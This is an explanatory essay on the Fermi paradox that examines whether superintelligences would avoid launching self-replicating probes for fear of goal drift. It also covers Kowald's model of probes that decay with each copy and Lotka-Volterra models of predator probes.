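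An AI might be able to watch for rivals from home. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Bzzzt Fermi Paradox*, thought that an advanced civilisation could survey distant stars and predict their condition at the time its probes would arrive. But a younger civilisation closer to the target might pass its own Singularity in the meantime. Astronomers see a star 1,000 light-years away as it was 1,000 years ago, and a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 10,000 years to get there. The prediction would have to cover 11,000 years, roughly the time humans took to get from the first farms to radio.

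Bradbury told Yudkowsky that, at the current stage of the galaxy, letting other civilisations pass through the Singularity is relatively free of risk, and that watching them might be useful. But if a superintelligence can tolerate an alien one with unknown goals, it is hard to see why it would not tolerate a copy of itself.

Rivals could also come from other galaxies. Five days before the exchange, Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Re: A Rare Earth review* that a galactic civilisation could fire a package of tiny robots at another galaxy using few of its resources. *Eternity in six hours* later reached the same conclusion about the resources needed, and Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports a paper by the astronomer David Kipping that extends Hart and Tipler's argument to other galaxies. Rivals would therefore have to be rare across a very large volume of space, which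 would leave little for deterrence to explain.

A superintelligence that fears colonies would also have to stop rivals who might come from its own solar system. Hixson imagined people in space habitats who hold unpopular beliefs, or want to escape a central government, drifting out towards the comets until they find they are already on a starship. Bradbury (2001), in *Re: Speculations about aliens*, suggested that a Matrioshka brain which dominated its solar system might forbid interstellar colonisation altogether, a ban much like those Robin Hanson later considered.

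### No probe without independent thought would do

An AI could try to avoid creating a rival by sending a probe too simple to become one. Yudkowsky's fifth condition, that no probe without independent thought could absorb a competing civilisation, rules this out. He found the condition reasonable from a human perspective but noted that it must hold for every mind a superintelligence could build. It is hard to imagine how anyone could establish that.

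The condition also sets a demanding task, absorbing a civilisation. That may take judgement, but most stars probably have no civilisation, and mining rubble to make more probes should take much less judgement. Bradbury's own work allows for such machines. He wrote in 1999 that a self-modifying mind might decide its interests differed from its mission, and that only a remote mind built not to modify itself had a chance of being kept to its orders. He meant this as an objection to expansion, but a builder could respond by making probes that don't modify themselves. Ćirković and Bradbury also allow that the simplest interstellar drones might escape the problems that signal delay causes for an intelligent colony.

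Bradbury did point out that obedience would slow a probe down. A Mars rover that had to wait for instructions from Houston on how to get around every rock would make very slow progress. But an AI with billions of years to spare can accept the delay. Even if simple probes needed 1,000 years to build copies at each star, instead of Tipler's 100, they would cross the galaxy in 22 million years.

A probe too simple to reinterpret its orders is still dangerous, because it is the kind of mindless replicator that worried Sagan and Newman. Such probes also do little for an AI that cares only about events at home. Bradbury argued that bringing matter back from other stars takes a great deal of energy, and that energy beamed home adds to the heat a Matrioshka brain must get rid of. The probes are worth sending if the AI values what they do elsewhere or wants to stop others from using the stars.

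### Fragmented minds fragment further

Yudkowsky's last condition was that a fragment will also tend to split, so a single colony could start an exponential problem. "Looks that way to me," Bradbury replied, though he expected the problem to grow slowly because each new mind needs to encounter a large concentration of matter. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* adds that colonisation cannot be exponential, since every entity takes up space. At a fixed speed, the number of occupied stars can grow only with the cube of time at first, and with the square once the expansion fills the thickness of the galactic disc.

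Even if splitting is slow, the risk to the founder grows as the number of fragments increases. If each fragment independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the founder, the chance that at least one of 1,000 fragments attacks is 63 per cent.

However, this condition fits badly with the hypothesis it is meant to support. If virtually all superintelligences decline to found colonies, a colony run by a superintelligence should decline too, leaving the founder with only one neighbour to worry about. For colonies to keep multiplying, the descendants must be bolder than their parent. Drift could make them so, and selection would then spread the bolder ones. But if some superintelligences are bold enough to expand, universal restraint can no longer explain the silence.

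### An illustration of the decision to launch

The conditions bear on the earlier test of whether to launch, which compares qV with (1 − q)L. As an illustration and not an estimate, suppose a faithful lineage is worth 1 to the founder (V), a rival lineage costs it 10 (L), and staying at home is worth 0. If the chance of drift is d, which is 1 − q, the average value of launching is

(1 − d) × 1 − d × 10 = 1 − 11d

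Launching is worthwhile only if this is greater than 0, so d must be below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. That limit is strict for a long expansion, because a single line of probes passing through 20,000 generations would meet it only if the chance of a lasting change at each copying were below about 1 in 210,000.

Now suppose that other civilisations will take the stars if the founder doesn't, that the founder values this outcome at −2, and that launching prevents it. Staying at home is then worth −2, so launching is better if 1 − 11d is greater than −2. This raises the limit on d to 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent.

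If d lies between those two limits, an AI should stay at home if it expects all the others to do so, but launch first if it expects any of them to launch. Universal restraint can then persist only while each AI trusts the rest. They would find it hard to check whether that trust is justified, because news from across the galaxy may be tens of thousands of years old.

In the calculation so far, every drifted lineage is a complete rival. Suppose instead that drifted descendants keep a share s of the founder's goals, produce that share of the benefit, and cause the remaining share of the harm. Each drifted lineage is then worth s − 10(1 − s), and the highest acceptable chance of drift rises quickly as s increases.

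| Share of goals that drifted descendants keep | Limit on d if the stars would stay empty | Limit on d if others would take them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 27% |
| Half | 18% | 55% |
| Three-quarters | 36% | No limit |
| Nine-tenths | 91% | No limit |

"No limit" means the founder should launch even if drift is certain. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he expected slightly diverged minds to remain a net benefit to each other. The argument's weak point is its assumption that value falls in proportion to the change in the goal. A founder that wants the galaxy full of happy, conscious beings could lose nearly everything it values if its descendants kept every part of the goal except consciousness.

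The harm a rival would do matters just as much. If that harm is set at 1 instead of 10 and the stars are empty, the founder can accept any chance of drift below one half. Bradbury's 1999 message supports a low figure, because he thought that structures the size of a solar system would be very difficult to destroy across interstellar distances and that defending them might therefore take little effort. A founder could reasonably choose a much higher figure if it thought a rival might find a way to destroy them. At 1,000, the highest acceptable chance of drift falls to about 1 in 1,000.

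The result also depends on whether the agent values growth or only its own safety. An AI that wants only to survive may gain nothing from even a perfectly faithful colony, so if the stars are empty, any chance that the colony will be hostile is enough to keep it at home. But if leaving the stars to others still means a loss of 2, it should launch whenever the chance of hostility is below 1 in 5.

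In 2004, Yudkowsky distinguished between goals that refer to the agent itself and goals that do not. Copies of an AI that wants paperclips all want the same thing, but if an AI wants *itself* to survive, its copies want different things from the moment they separate, even though their goals were copied perfectly. Bradbury's fear makes most sense for this second type of AI, and error correction would not relieve it.

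Most AIs may avoid founding colonies, or simply have no wish to grow. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* reports a suggestion by Martin Rees and Mario Livio that AIs may not be expansionist, but objects that an AI aggressive enough to destroy its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. Even if most AIs stayed put, the exceptions could still expand. In *Re: SETI/ASTRO*, Yudkowsky (July 2001) also expected superintelligences to be either Darwinian, and so inclined to spread, or Friendly, with little in between. In his view, a Friendly AI has no particular attachment to its own safety and might set out to rescue strangers. Bradbury thought this motive extremely anthropocentric and expected superintelligences to prefer to watch.

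## Kowald's model of probes that decay with each copy

An expansion could also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. In 2015 NASA's Dawn spacecraft reached Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, and found no sign of a self-replicating probe, though the belt should suit one because it has plenty of raw material and weak gravity. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) offered an explanation from his own field, the biology of ageing. He suggested that each probe builds copies slightly worse than itself, until one of them can no longer build anything that works.

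### Error catastrophe in cells

A cell stores the designs for its proteins in DNA. Large molecular machines called ribosomes read working copies of those designs and build the proteins. According to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, ribosomes make about one error in 10,000, compared with one in 100 million when a cell copies its DNA. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins that other ribosomes made. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel asked what happens when faulty ribosomes build the next ones.

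Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, give Orgel's model as

e_(t+1) = E + αe_t

Here e_t is the error rate at one stage and e_(t+1) the rate at the next. E is the baseline error that the machinery adds at each stage, and α measures how strongly errors in the old machinery cause errors in the new. If α is 1 or more, the error rate grows without limit, which is an error catastrophe. If α is less than 1, the rate climbs to E/(1 − α) and stays there.

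Suppose the baseline error rate is one in 10,000. With α at 0.5, the rate settles at two in 10,000. With α at 1.5, it reaches 1.7 per cent after ten rounds and nearly 100 per cent after twenty.

Kowald acknowledges that living cells normally stay on the safe side of the threshold. It is still unclear whether such errors contribute to ageing. Many experiments found no more faulty proteins in old cells than in young ones, but Zheng and colleagues replaced one gene in yeast and saw about 8 per cent fewer errors and 9 per cent longer life. They also point out that a stable error rate can still be too high for a cell to work properly. A lineage of probes might likewise stop getting worse only after it had lost the ability to copy itself.

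### The model and its numbers

A probe's tools cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, and they make the tools of the next probe. A lathe with a slightly bent guide rail may cut a slightly bent rail for its successor, much like the defective lever arm in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Kowald assumes that these inherited faults are normal and that they add up. A checksum would not detect them because the software does not change.

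His model has two formulas. The first gives a probe's function, S, after n generations:

S(n) = q^n

The quality parameter q is the share of function that survives each copying. (It has nothing to do with the q in the earlier test of whether to launch.) The second formula gives the time a copy takes:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

S_d is the level of function at which copying fails, and k sets the overall speed. As S falls towards S_d, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the copying time shoots up. Kowald set q at 0.95, S_d at 0.1 and k at 425, so that the first copy takes 500 years. The formulas then give these values:

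| Generation | Function left | Copying time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |
| 45 | 9.9% | Copying fails |

Kowald assumed that stars are 5 light-years apart and that probes fly at a hundredth of the speed of light, so each flight takes 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the second 100 in another 114,000. The frontier slows as it approaches a limit of 225 light-years, which it never reaches. Probes that copied themselves perfectly would have covered those 225 light-years in 45,000 years.

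If Kowald's model were right, it would explain an empty sky quite well. Even 10,000 civilisations, each surrounded by a sphere of probes 225 light-years in radius, would occupy only about 6 per cent of the galactic disc, so Earth's position outside them would need no special explanation.

But the numbers are illustrative, and the limit depends heavily on q. If the probes lost 1 per cent of function with each copy instead of 5, the lineage would last 229 generations and reach about 1,150 light-years. At 0.01 per cent, it would last some 23,000 generations, enough to cross the galaxy. Kowald's original probes would also get ten times as far if their stops were 50 light-years apart.

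The formula also leaves out half of Orgel's result, which is that the error rate can settle at a stable level. In the formula, any q below 1 eventually leads to breakdown. Kowald anticipated this objection. He conceded that a builder could in principle make a probe accurate enough to avoid error catastrophe, as cells do, and said that the formula only illustrates what happens to probes below that threshold of accuracy. His explanation of the silence therefore depends on his reasons for thinking that every builder would choose a probe below the threshold.

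### Why short-lived builders might accept decay

Kowald expected self-replicating probes to develop from mining. A civilisation that already has machines for processing ore and making parts on distant asteroids would need only the right blueprints to make them self-replicating. It could send them to nearby stars for science or as a military early warning. But the benefits shrink with distance, because remote stars pose less of a threat, each new system adds less to the builders' knowledge, and the results take too long to arrive. Even perfect probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away.

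Kowald compared that wait with a lifetime. The longest-lived animals on Earth live for 100 to 200 years. Accidents and disease would limit the average life to about 1,000 years even if a species abolished ageing, so he took a few millennia as a generous upper guess for aliens. Builders with such lifespans would want fast probes, but a more accurate probe takes longer to copy because it rejects more parts and has to build more inspection equipment. Very low accuracy also slows copying, since poor tools work slowly. Kowald concluded that copying is fastest at an intermediate accuracy, which is too low to avoid error catastrophe.

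We can test this with Kowald's own numbers. If an accurate probe took 1,000 years to copy itself instead of 500, but its copies never got worse, the decaying probes would have reached 15 light-years after about 3,100 years and the accurate ones only 10. The accurate probes would take the lead at about 110 light-years, after some 33,000 years. A builder who will be dead in 3,000 years therefore does better with decaying probes, as Kowald says.

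He gives less reason to think that the fastest design must lie below the threshold. He drew the curve relating accuracy to speed roughly, without measurements, and if careful construction prevented enough breakdowns, the fastest probe might also be an accurate one. A parallel from biology partly counts against him. *The hyperfunction theory* describes the disposable soma idea, that organisms with limited resources devote too little to maintenance to keep their bodies from ageing. The germline, the line of cells that produces the next generation, does not age in this way. A probe's copying machinery is closer to a germline than to a body, because every later copy depends on it.

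A blog post, *Alien robots can't conquer the galaxy because they keep breaking down* (2016), objects that a civilisation which expects to keep expanding would benefit from an error-free probe. Not every civilisation need be short-sighted, and one that plans far ahead would be enough to fill the galaxy. Humans have at least started buildings that they did not expect to live to see finished.

### An AI with no fixed lifespan

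Kowald's assumption about lifespans applies to biological creatures. An AI that keeps backups and replaces worn parts has no obvious age at which it must die, and Bradbury expected superintelligences to plan over billions of years. On that timescale, the first 33,000 years hardly matter. The accurate probes in the example would take 30 million years to cross the galaxy, and the decaying ones would have stalled long before then.

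Kowald's second assumption, that resources are always finite, does apply to an AI. It would still prefer to finish sooner. If it were racing a rival for stars within 50 light-years, it might send the decaying probes first, but it could send accurate ones behind them and would have good reason to.

An AI that lasts long enough to care about the far side of the galaxy has probably had to solve the copying problem already. If it replaced its hardware every 1,000 years, using tools made by earlier tools, it would go through a million rounds of copying in a billion years. A line of probes needs only 20,000 rounds to cross the galaxy. Unlike a lone probe, the AI could have many factories at home and use them to check one another's output. But if its tools still got 5 per cent worse with every round, it would not survive long enough for the far side of the galaxy to matter to it.

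### Parts that a probe cannot make

Probes also cannot make all of their own parts, a limit that patience would not remove. A NASA study in 1980 assumed that a replicating factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own components and would get the rest from home. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), the metallurgist Peter Marinko argued that the remaining few per cent are the hardest to make, including semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. Even wire insulation is a problem, because nearly all of it on Earth is plastic from the petrochemical industry.

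In a follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), Marinko calculated how many copies a factory could make if it carried a stock of such parts from star to star. The number is the size of the stock divided by the amount each copy uses. If a 100-ton probe can make 96 per cent of itself, each copy needs 4 tons of imported parts, so a stock of 400 tons is enough for 100 copies. Dividing the stock among the descendants would not raise that total. Kowald's lineage could spread to well over 100,000 stars before it failed, so a shortage of parts could stop the expansion much sooner than decay would.

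Probes also age in flight. Marinko notes that there is almost no evidence of how machines hold up beyond about 50 years, the age of the Voyager spacecraft, and Kowald's probes spend ten times as long on every trip. Radiation damages their materials, solder joints slowly change, and the repair equipment deteriorates too.

These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone could build such a probe soon, but weaker reasons to think that no civilisation ever could. Marinko himself says that building one would not violate the laws of physics. An AI with a million years might design computers that a probe can make from asteroid rock.

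### Replication, failure and selection

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, answers that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. If each probe makes five copies, for example, the population grows as long as fewer than four in five fail before reproducing. This answer works for accidents such as collisions in flight, but not for Kowald's kind of failure, which gets more likely with each generation until no copy can reproduce, however many are made.

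Ellery credits the point about failure rates to Ashworth's *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (2022), which replies to papers claiming that such probes must fail after a certain number of generations. Ashworth considered growth rates, propulsion and the motives of both the builders and the machines, and concluded that probes might spread freely across the galaxy if conditions were favourable at the start. The machines' motives matter to Kowald's argument because an intelligent probe that wants the expansion to continue could take extra time to copy itself accurately, even if its short-lived builders saw no need for it.

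Ellery also replies to Kowald, first suggesting error-correcting codes, which protect the stored description but don't correct physical faults such as bent guide rails. His other suggestion, precision measurement and calibration, does address those faults. A probe could check its parts against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star and never wears out. If it corrected any parts that failed the check, the parent's faults would have less effect on the copy. In Orgel's terms, this lowers α, and if α falls below 1, the error rate settles.

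Tools can even make better tools than themselves. Randy Chung, a reader who replied to Marinko, pointed out that humans began with stones and bones and eventually built machines that could make more accurate machines. Marinko answered that humans had a whole planet of concentrated ores, water and air. That is a fair point about the resources required, but it does not support the assumption that every copy must be worse than its parent.

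Kowald's model also leaves out selection, because it gives all probes in a generation the same level of function. Real copies would vary, and under his second formula the better ones would reproduce faster. Suppose that each probe makes five copies, and that each copy loses between 0 and 10 per cent of its parent's function, with every value equally likely. The average loss is still 5 per cent, but the best of the five loses only about 1.7 per cent on average. A line that always continued through the best copy would last about 137 generations instead of 45 and reach nearly 700 light-years. If some copies were better than their parents, the line might never fail.

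### Loss of function without a change of goals

Decay of this kind would halt an expansion that its founder wanted to continue. It involves no goal drift, because Kowald assumes that probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". A probe in the 44th generation has the same instructions as the first but needs 91,000 years to build a copy. In the earlier test of whether to launch, a founder that foresaw decay would lower its estimate of V, the value of a faithful lineage, but would have no reason to raise L, the harm that a drifted lineage does. Decay would also make rivals less dangerous, because a hostile lineage would wear out too.

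In a real probe, function and goals would be harder to separate. Decay could damage the hardware that protects the stored goals, and selection could keep a lineage working at the expense of its mission. Marinko argues that living things rely on selection in this way, tolerating many errors and losing most of their offspring. Builders who let a lineage of probes do the same would have "lost the ability to say what it will become".

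## Models of probes that prey on other probes

The Nadjs warned in their letter to Physics Today that a lineage of probes that changes over the generations might become a danger to its relatives. A mutant that uses other probes as raw material is a predator probe, and the probes it consumes are its prey. A civilisation could also deliberately build probes to hunt other probes, an idea that Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, traces to Sagan and Newman and to an earlier work by Stull (1979).

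In *Astrobiology*, a review of research on life in the universe, Chyba and Hand (2005) applied the idea of accidental predation to the Fermi paradox. They complained that people who model the colonisation of the galaxy put great faith in exponential growth and pay little attention to ecology. They credited S. R. Palumbi with the suggestion that evolving machines could come to eat one another. Predators in the resulting food chain would limit the number of probes and so slow their spread. Chyba and Hand also warned against assuming that an evolving machine will keep the behaviour its builder wanted. But they doubted that anyone could confidently choose the numbers for such a model.

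Their suggestion leaves two things to work out: how much predators would slow the frontier, and how many probes they would leave behind it.

### Whether predators can catch the frontier

Wiley thought predators would hardly slow the expansion, because they would have trouble catching their prey. Unlike animals on Earth, which rest, sleep and double back, probes keep moving outward from home in every direction at top speed. A predator could not easily attack another probe between stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so it would have to strike while its prey had stopped to build copies. But the predator has to stop and build copies too, so it gets no closer. Wiley allowed that a predator that skipped some of its stops could overtake its prey, though only in the direction it was travelling.

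Wiley compared the original probes to bacteria spreading in a disc across a petri dish. A predator that arises later starts a second disc inside the first, and if both discs grow at the same speed, the second never covers the first. A predator that arises east of the home world therefore cannot catch the originals' western frontier before that frontier reaches the edge of the galaxy. But it might block their way east and leave a region there that they never visit, which Wiley called a predator shadow. If predators arose at enough places around the home world, they could enclose the originals completely.

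Wiley gave two reasons why this would not explain an empty sky. First, probes from other civilisations would fill the gaps, and a few civilisations would be enough if predators only blocked expansion into the regions behind them. Second, surrounding even one civilisation would take many separate mutations, which he thought good engineering could prevent.

Physicists study the same kind of race under the name chase-escape. Kumar, Grassberger and Dhar (2020), in *Chase-Escape Percolation on the 2D Square Lattice*, simulated it on a grid. Prey spread to empty neighbouring squares at a rate p. Predators spread at a rate of 1, but only to squares that hold prey, which they eat and replace. The prey have some chance of surviving indefinitely if p is above about 0.49, even when the predators spread twice as fast, because a prey square usually has more empty neighbours than a predator square has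 prey neighbours. On a network that branches without loops, the prey can be slower still. If every site leads to five new ones, they need only about an eighteenth of the predators' rate.

This supports Wiley on whether the prey would survive. It also supports Chyba and Hand on whether the expansion would slow down, but only if the predators are faster. The two fronts then travel together, and Kumar and colleagues found that the prey's front moves more slowly than it would without predators. If the prey are faster, their front pulls away. Even a large delay would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox. If predators cut the frontier's speed to a tenth, Tipler's 4 million years would become 40 million.

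More frequent mutation may not change the outcome much. In *Chase-escape with conversion on the complete graph*, Junge and Rodríguez (2025) studied a model in which prey occasionally turn into predators spontaneously and every site is linked to every other. They proved that, as the network grows, the prey almost certainly reach every site if they spread faster than the predators, and almost certainly miss some if they spread more slowly. Spontaneous conversion affects the odds only when the two rates are equal. The galaxy is a very different network, because a probe can't travel directly from any star to any other, but the theorem suggests that relative speed matters more than how often predators appear.

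Probes can outrun predators only while there are new stars to reach. Wiley conceded that in a finite galaxy, perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out perfectly defenceless prey, although he saw no reason to assume either. At Tipler's pace, the original probes would run out of new stars after about 4 million years, and predators moving at the same speed could cross the galaxy in about another 4 million. Both periods are a tiny part of the galaxy's age, so for nearly all of that time the outcome would depend on how predators and prey fared once they shared the same stars.

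### The Lotka-Volterra equations

Models of probes that prey on other probes usually start from a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra derived independently. According to *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction*, Volterra wanted to explain the catches at three Adriatic fishing ports between 1903 and 1923. He treated big and small fish like gas molecules that collide at random, with some chance at each collision that the big fish eats the small one. Lotka had found the equations through his work on chemical reactions.

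If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. The right-hand sides contain four terms:

- αx is the growth of the prey. With no predators and unlimited food, they multiply exponentially. (This α has nothing to do with the one in Orgel's model.)
- βxy is the number of prey that predators eat. It contains both x and y because, as *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation* explains, the chance of a meeting is proportional to the density of each population.
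- δxy is the number of new predators that this food supports. The constants β and δ differ because a predator may need to eat several prey to produce one offspring.
- γy is the number of predators that die. With no prey, this is the only term left in the second equation, so the predators dwindle to nothing.

Together the terms produce cycles. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply and eat them faster than they can breed. The prey become scarce, the predators starve, and the prey recover.

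The populations hold steady only if x equals γ/δ and y equals α/β. The steady number of prey does not depend on how fast the prey breed. If they breed faster, the extra prey feed extra predators. A builder who responded to predators by making its probes copy themselves faster would end up with more predators and the same number of prey.

### Forgan's network of stars

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, applied these equations to a network of 500 stars. The stars lie in a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre of the galaxy, where he assumed conditions were suitable for life, and are joined by the shortest set of links that connects them all. Each star has its own predators and prey. Some of both leave for neighbouring stars, and more leave if the probes are faster or the neighbours are closer. The simulation starts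 with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star and none elsewhere.

Forgan counted probes in thousands and time in millions of years. In most runs he set α at 0.6, β at 1.333, δ at 1 and γ at 1. He also gave the prey at each star a ceiling, K, of 20 (20,000 probes), which changes their growth term to αx(1 − x/K). Growth slows as the prey approach the ceiling and stops when they reach it.

| What Forgan simulated | What happened |
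|---|---|
| One star, no ceiling | Both populations cycle every 8.6 million years, out of step with each other |
| One star, ceiling of 20 | The cycles shrink until both populations are steady |
| 500 stars, same rates everywhere | Stars cycle every 9.17 million years, then settle |
| The same, with a million times less travel | Stars behave differently for 200 to 400 million years, then settle at similar totals |
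| Prey growth rate between 0.5 and 2, depending on the star | No steady state; the main period is 8.77 million years, with a wide spread |
| Ceiling between 5 and 30, depending on the star | Smaller fluctuations with no main period; at one star the prey rise and fall about every 100 million years |
| Travel rate varying up to tenfold between stars | Predators and prey at a single star cycle at different rates, but across the whole network they keep the same period |

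The periods mostly reflect the rates Forgan chose. Ellery gives the length of a cycle as 2π times the square root of the product of the two species' characteristic times. With Forgan's rates, this formula gives 8.1 million years, close to the 8.6 million in the simulation. Those rates are very slow: without predators, Forgan's prey take 1.2 million years to double their numbers, whereas Tipler's probes build their copies in 100 years. If all four rates were a thousand times higher, the cycles at each star would be a thousand times shorter.

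The final numbers would be the same, however, because they depend only on the ratios between the rates. We can work them out by setting the changes in both populations to zero:

x = γ/δ = 1

y = (α/β)(1 − x/K) = 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43

So each star ends up with about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. Travel between stars does not change these numbers when every star is alike, because each star receives as many probes as it sends. Predators reduce the prey by 95 per cent from the ceiling of 20,000 per star, leaving half a million across the 500 stars instead of a possible 10 million.

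In the model, predators cut the number of original probes by 95 per cent, but that still leaves 1,000 of them around every star, or 1,400 self-replicating probes counting the predators. A search able to detect 20,000 probes would probably detect 1,400 too. Chyba and Hand mention a 1985 estimate by Robert Freitas that more than 99.999 per cent of the space around the Sun remained unexplored at the resolution needed to spot a probe under 10 metres long. If that is why nobody has seen any, predation isn't needed to explain the lack of sightings.

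Predator-prey cycles also do little to explain why no probes have been seen. Humans have been searching for less than a century, so they would see only one moment of any cycle, and that moment might fall in a trough. But in the runs that settle, the troughs fade, and even the slowest run settles in no more than 400 million years, about 4 per cent of the galaxy's age. Forgan concluded that predation is "weak at best, and in effect not a solution at all". Kipping accepted this conclusion seven years later.

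### How far the result depends on the chosen rates

Nobody has measured these rates, and different rates would give different results. Fuge, in *Are self-replicating extraterrestrial spy probes eating each other?*, quotes the mathematician Lewis Mitchell as saying that a model with this many adjustable parameters can produce almost any behaviour. Ecologists can estimate the rates by watching animals, but Mitchell noted that collecting such data on alien probes would already solve the Fermi paradox.

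If predators were a thousand times better at finding prey, for example, β and δ would both be a thousand times higher, and the steady numbers would fall to one original probe and less than half a predator per star. Probes come in whole numbers, so the equations no longer make sense for numbers this small. Ecologists call this the atto-fox problem, after a model in which the population falls to a billionth of a billionth of a fox and then recovers. Real populations of only a few individuals often die out. Probes from neighbouring stars might later restock the empty systems, but at any moment many stars, possibly including the Sun, would have no probes.

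Forgan showed that predation fails as an explanation at the rates he tried, though he didn't rule out every possible rate. A defender of the idea could propose a sufficiently efficient predator, but it would have to die out when it ran short of prey, even with an asteroid belt nearby. At Tipler's 1,000 tons apiece, 20,000 probes would weigh 20 million tons, about a hundred-billionth of the mass of the Sun's asteroid belt. A predator that could consume only other probes would therefore leave nearly all the raw material around it unused.

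### Predators that can also mine

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, made this objection to Forgan's model. A fox cannot live on grass, so it starves without rabbits. A predator probe descends from a machine that mines rock. The mutation that makes it a predator breaks its ability to recognise other probes as its own kind, and there is no reason why the same accident should also destroy its ability to mine. They therefore gave the predators a second source of growth, and let some prey turn into predators all the time:

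dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

A is the rate at which predators multiply by using ordinary resources. B is the rate at which prey mutate into predators, so Bx is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second. Chen and colleagues assumed that A is greater than γ, so predators can survive on those resources alone, and that B is small. In their main example, α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2, δ is 0.1, A is 0.95 and B is 0.01. They started with 300 prey and 300 predators and did not specify the unit of time.

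The cycles disappear, and so do the originals. The first equation can be rewritten as

dx/dt = x(α − B − βy)

With these numbers, the original probes decline whenever there are more than 1.98 predators. In Lotka and Volterra's version, the predators would then run short of prey and fall back below that limit. Here they keep multiplying, because they grow at a rate of A − γ, or 0.75, even when rock is their only food. The originals therefore decline faster and faster. The 300 predators in the example are 150 times the limit, so the originals collapse almost at once. After ten units of time there are more than half a million predators.

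The total number of probes therefore keeps growing exponentially, at a rate of 0.75 instead of the 1 expected without the mutation. The slower growth makes no practical difference to whether the galaxy fills up. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a survey of that year's research, summarizes the argument as a highly successful mutation replacing the species before it. Chen and colleagues expected such replacements to happen repeatedly, as new predators arose among the descendants of the old ones.

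Exponential growth cannot continue forever, but the originals would still die out as long as the predators levelled off at more than 1.98. Chen and colleagues found that the originals also disappear without constant mutation, when B is zero and predators arise only once.

Their model leaves out distance. It treats all the probes as one mixed population, whereas Forgan's spreads them over a network and Wiley's argument depends on the distances between them. At the frontier, the original probes could stay ahead of predators that are no faster than they are, so they would not go extinct until they ran out of new stars. Wiley's shadows also disappear if predators can live on asteroids, because such predators would carry on into the empty region and settle it, whereas predators that need prey must stop where the prey stop.

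Ellery argues that predator and prey populations would oscillate rather than go extinct, so the Fermi paradox would remain. He is right about the paradox, but the oscillation is a result of the older equations. If predators can mine, the kind of probe that the founder launched goes extinct, but other self-replicating probes survive.

### How rare the mutation would have to be

An error rate of about 1 in 29,000 copyings gives a single line of probes an even chance of crossing the galaxy unaltered. The founder needs a far lower rate, because one predator is enough and could arise at any of the roughly 100 billion copyings needed to fill the galaxy. For an even chance that none arises, the chance at each copying must be no more than about 1 in 140 billion. If thousands of probes share each star, as in Forgan's model, that limit is thousands of times lower.

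Few of the mutant lines that did appear would die out by chance. A lone predator might break down before it had any offspring, or its first few offspring might break down before they had any. At the rates Chen and colleagues used, the chance that its line dies out this way is γ/A, or about one in five, even if it never eats another probe.

These figures apply only to errors that turn a working probe into a working predator, which should be a small fraction of all errors. Most errors would be harmless or would disable the copy. Tipler's idea of designing probes so that damage ruins them would make the fraction smaller. Good error correction may well keep the rate below the limit of 1 in 140 billion, but the estimate has to cover every part of the design that could affect how a probe recognises its own kind, including what it learns after it is built.

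### A shutdown code tied to self-recognition

An obvious safeguard is code that shuts a probe down if it has mutated too far. The builder could define a range of acceptable variation, and any new copy outside it would stop gathering resources. Living cells can similarly destroy themselves when they cannot repair their DNA.

Chen and colleagues thought such a code could backfire because it links two abilities that would otherwise be separate, recognising kin and gathering resources, so one mutation could damage both. They compared this to a virus whose ability to spread is linked to how ill it makes people. A mutated probe might become a predator that no longer recognises the originals as kin and can no longer use anything else as raw material. This would make A zero, and the equations would be nearly the same as Lotka and Volterra's. The two populations would cycle or settle at fixed levels,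 and the number of probes would stop growing exponentially.

They therefore advised builders not to program such a shutdown. If foraging and self-recognition stay independent, any predator that arises will probably also be able to mine. It will replace the originals and keep multiplying, which they called "the wanted behavior" for self-replicating probes.

That advice suits a builder who wants the galaxy explored and does not mind which probes do it. An AI that wants its own goals pursued should instead prefer a fixed number of originals to exponential growth with no originals. If A is zero and the other rates are unchanged, the populations balance at about 1.9 originals to 2.0 predators. If the damaged code also made the predators break down 25 times as often, raising γ to 5, there would be about 48 originals for every two predators.

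Chen and colleagues also did not estimate how many predators the code would prevent when it worked. If it stopped 999 out of 1,000 mutants and made the remaining one dependent on eating originals, a founder that cared about fidelity would probably install it. The danger they describe would be more serious if the link between the two abilities itself caused predators to appear, which they thought conceivable.

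### What replacement would cost the founder

These models do not explain why we see no probes. In Forgan's model, predators leave plenty of probes around every star, and in Chen and colleagues' model, the predators themselves fill the galaxy. Unlike an astronomer counting probes, the founder may hardly care whether there are a billion or a trillion, but it should care a great deal whether they still pursue its goals.

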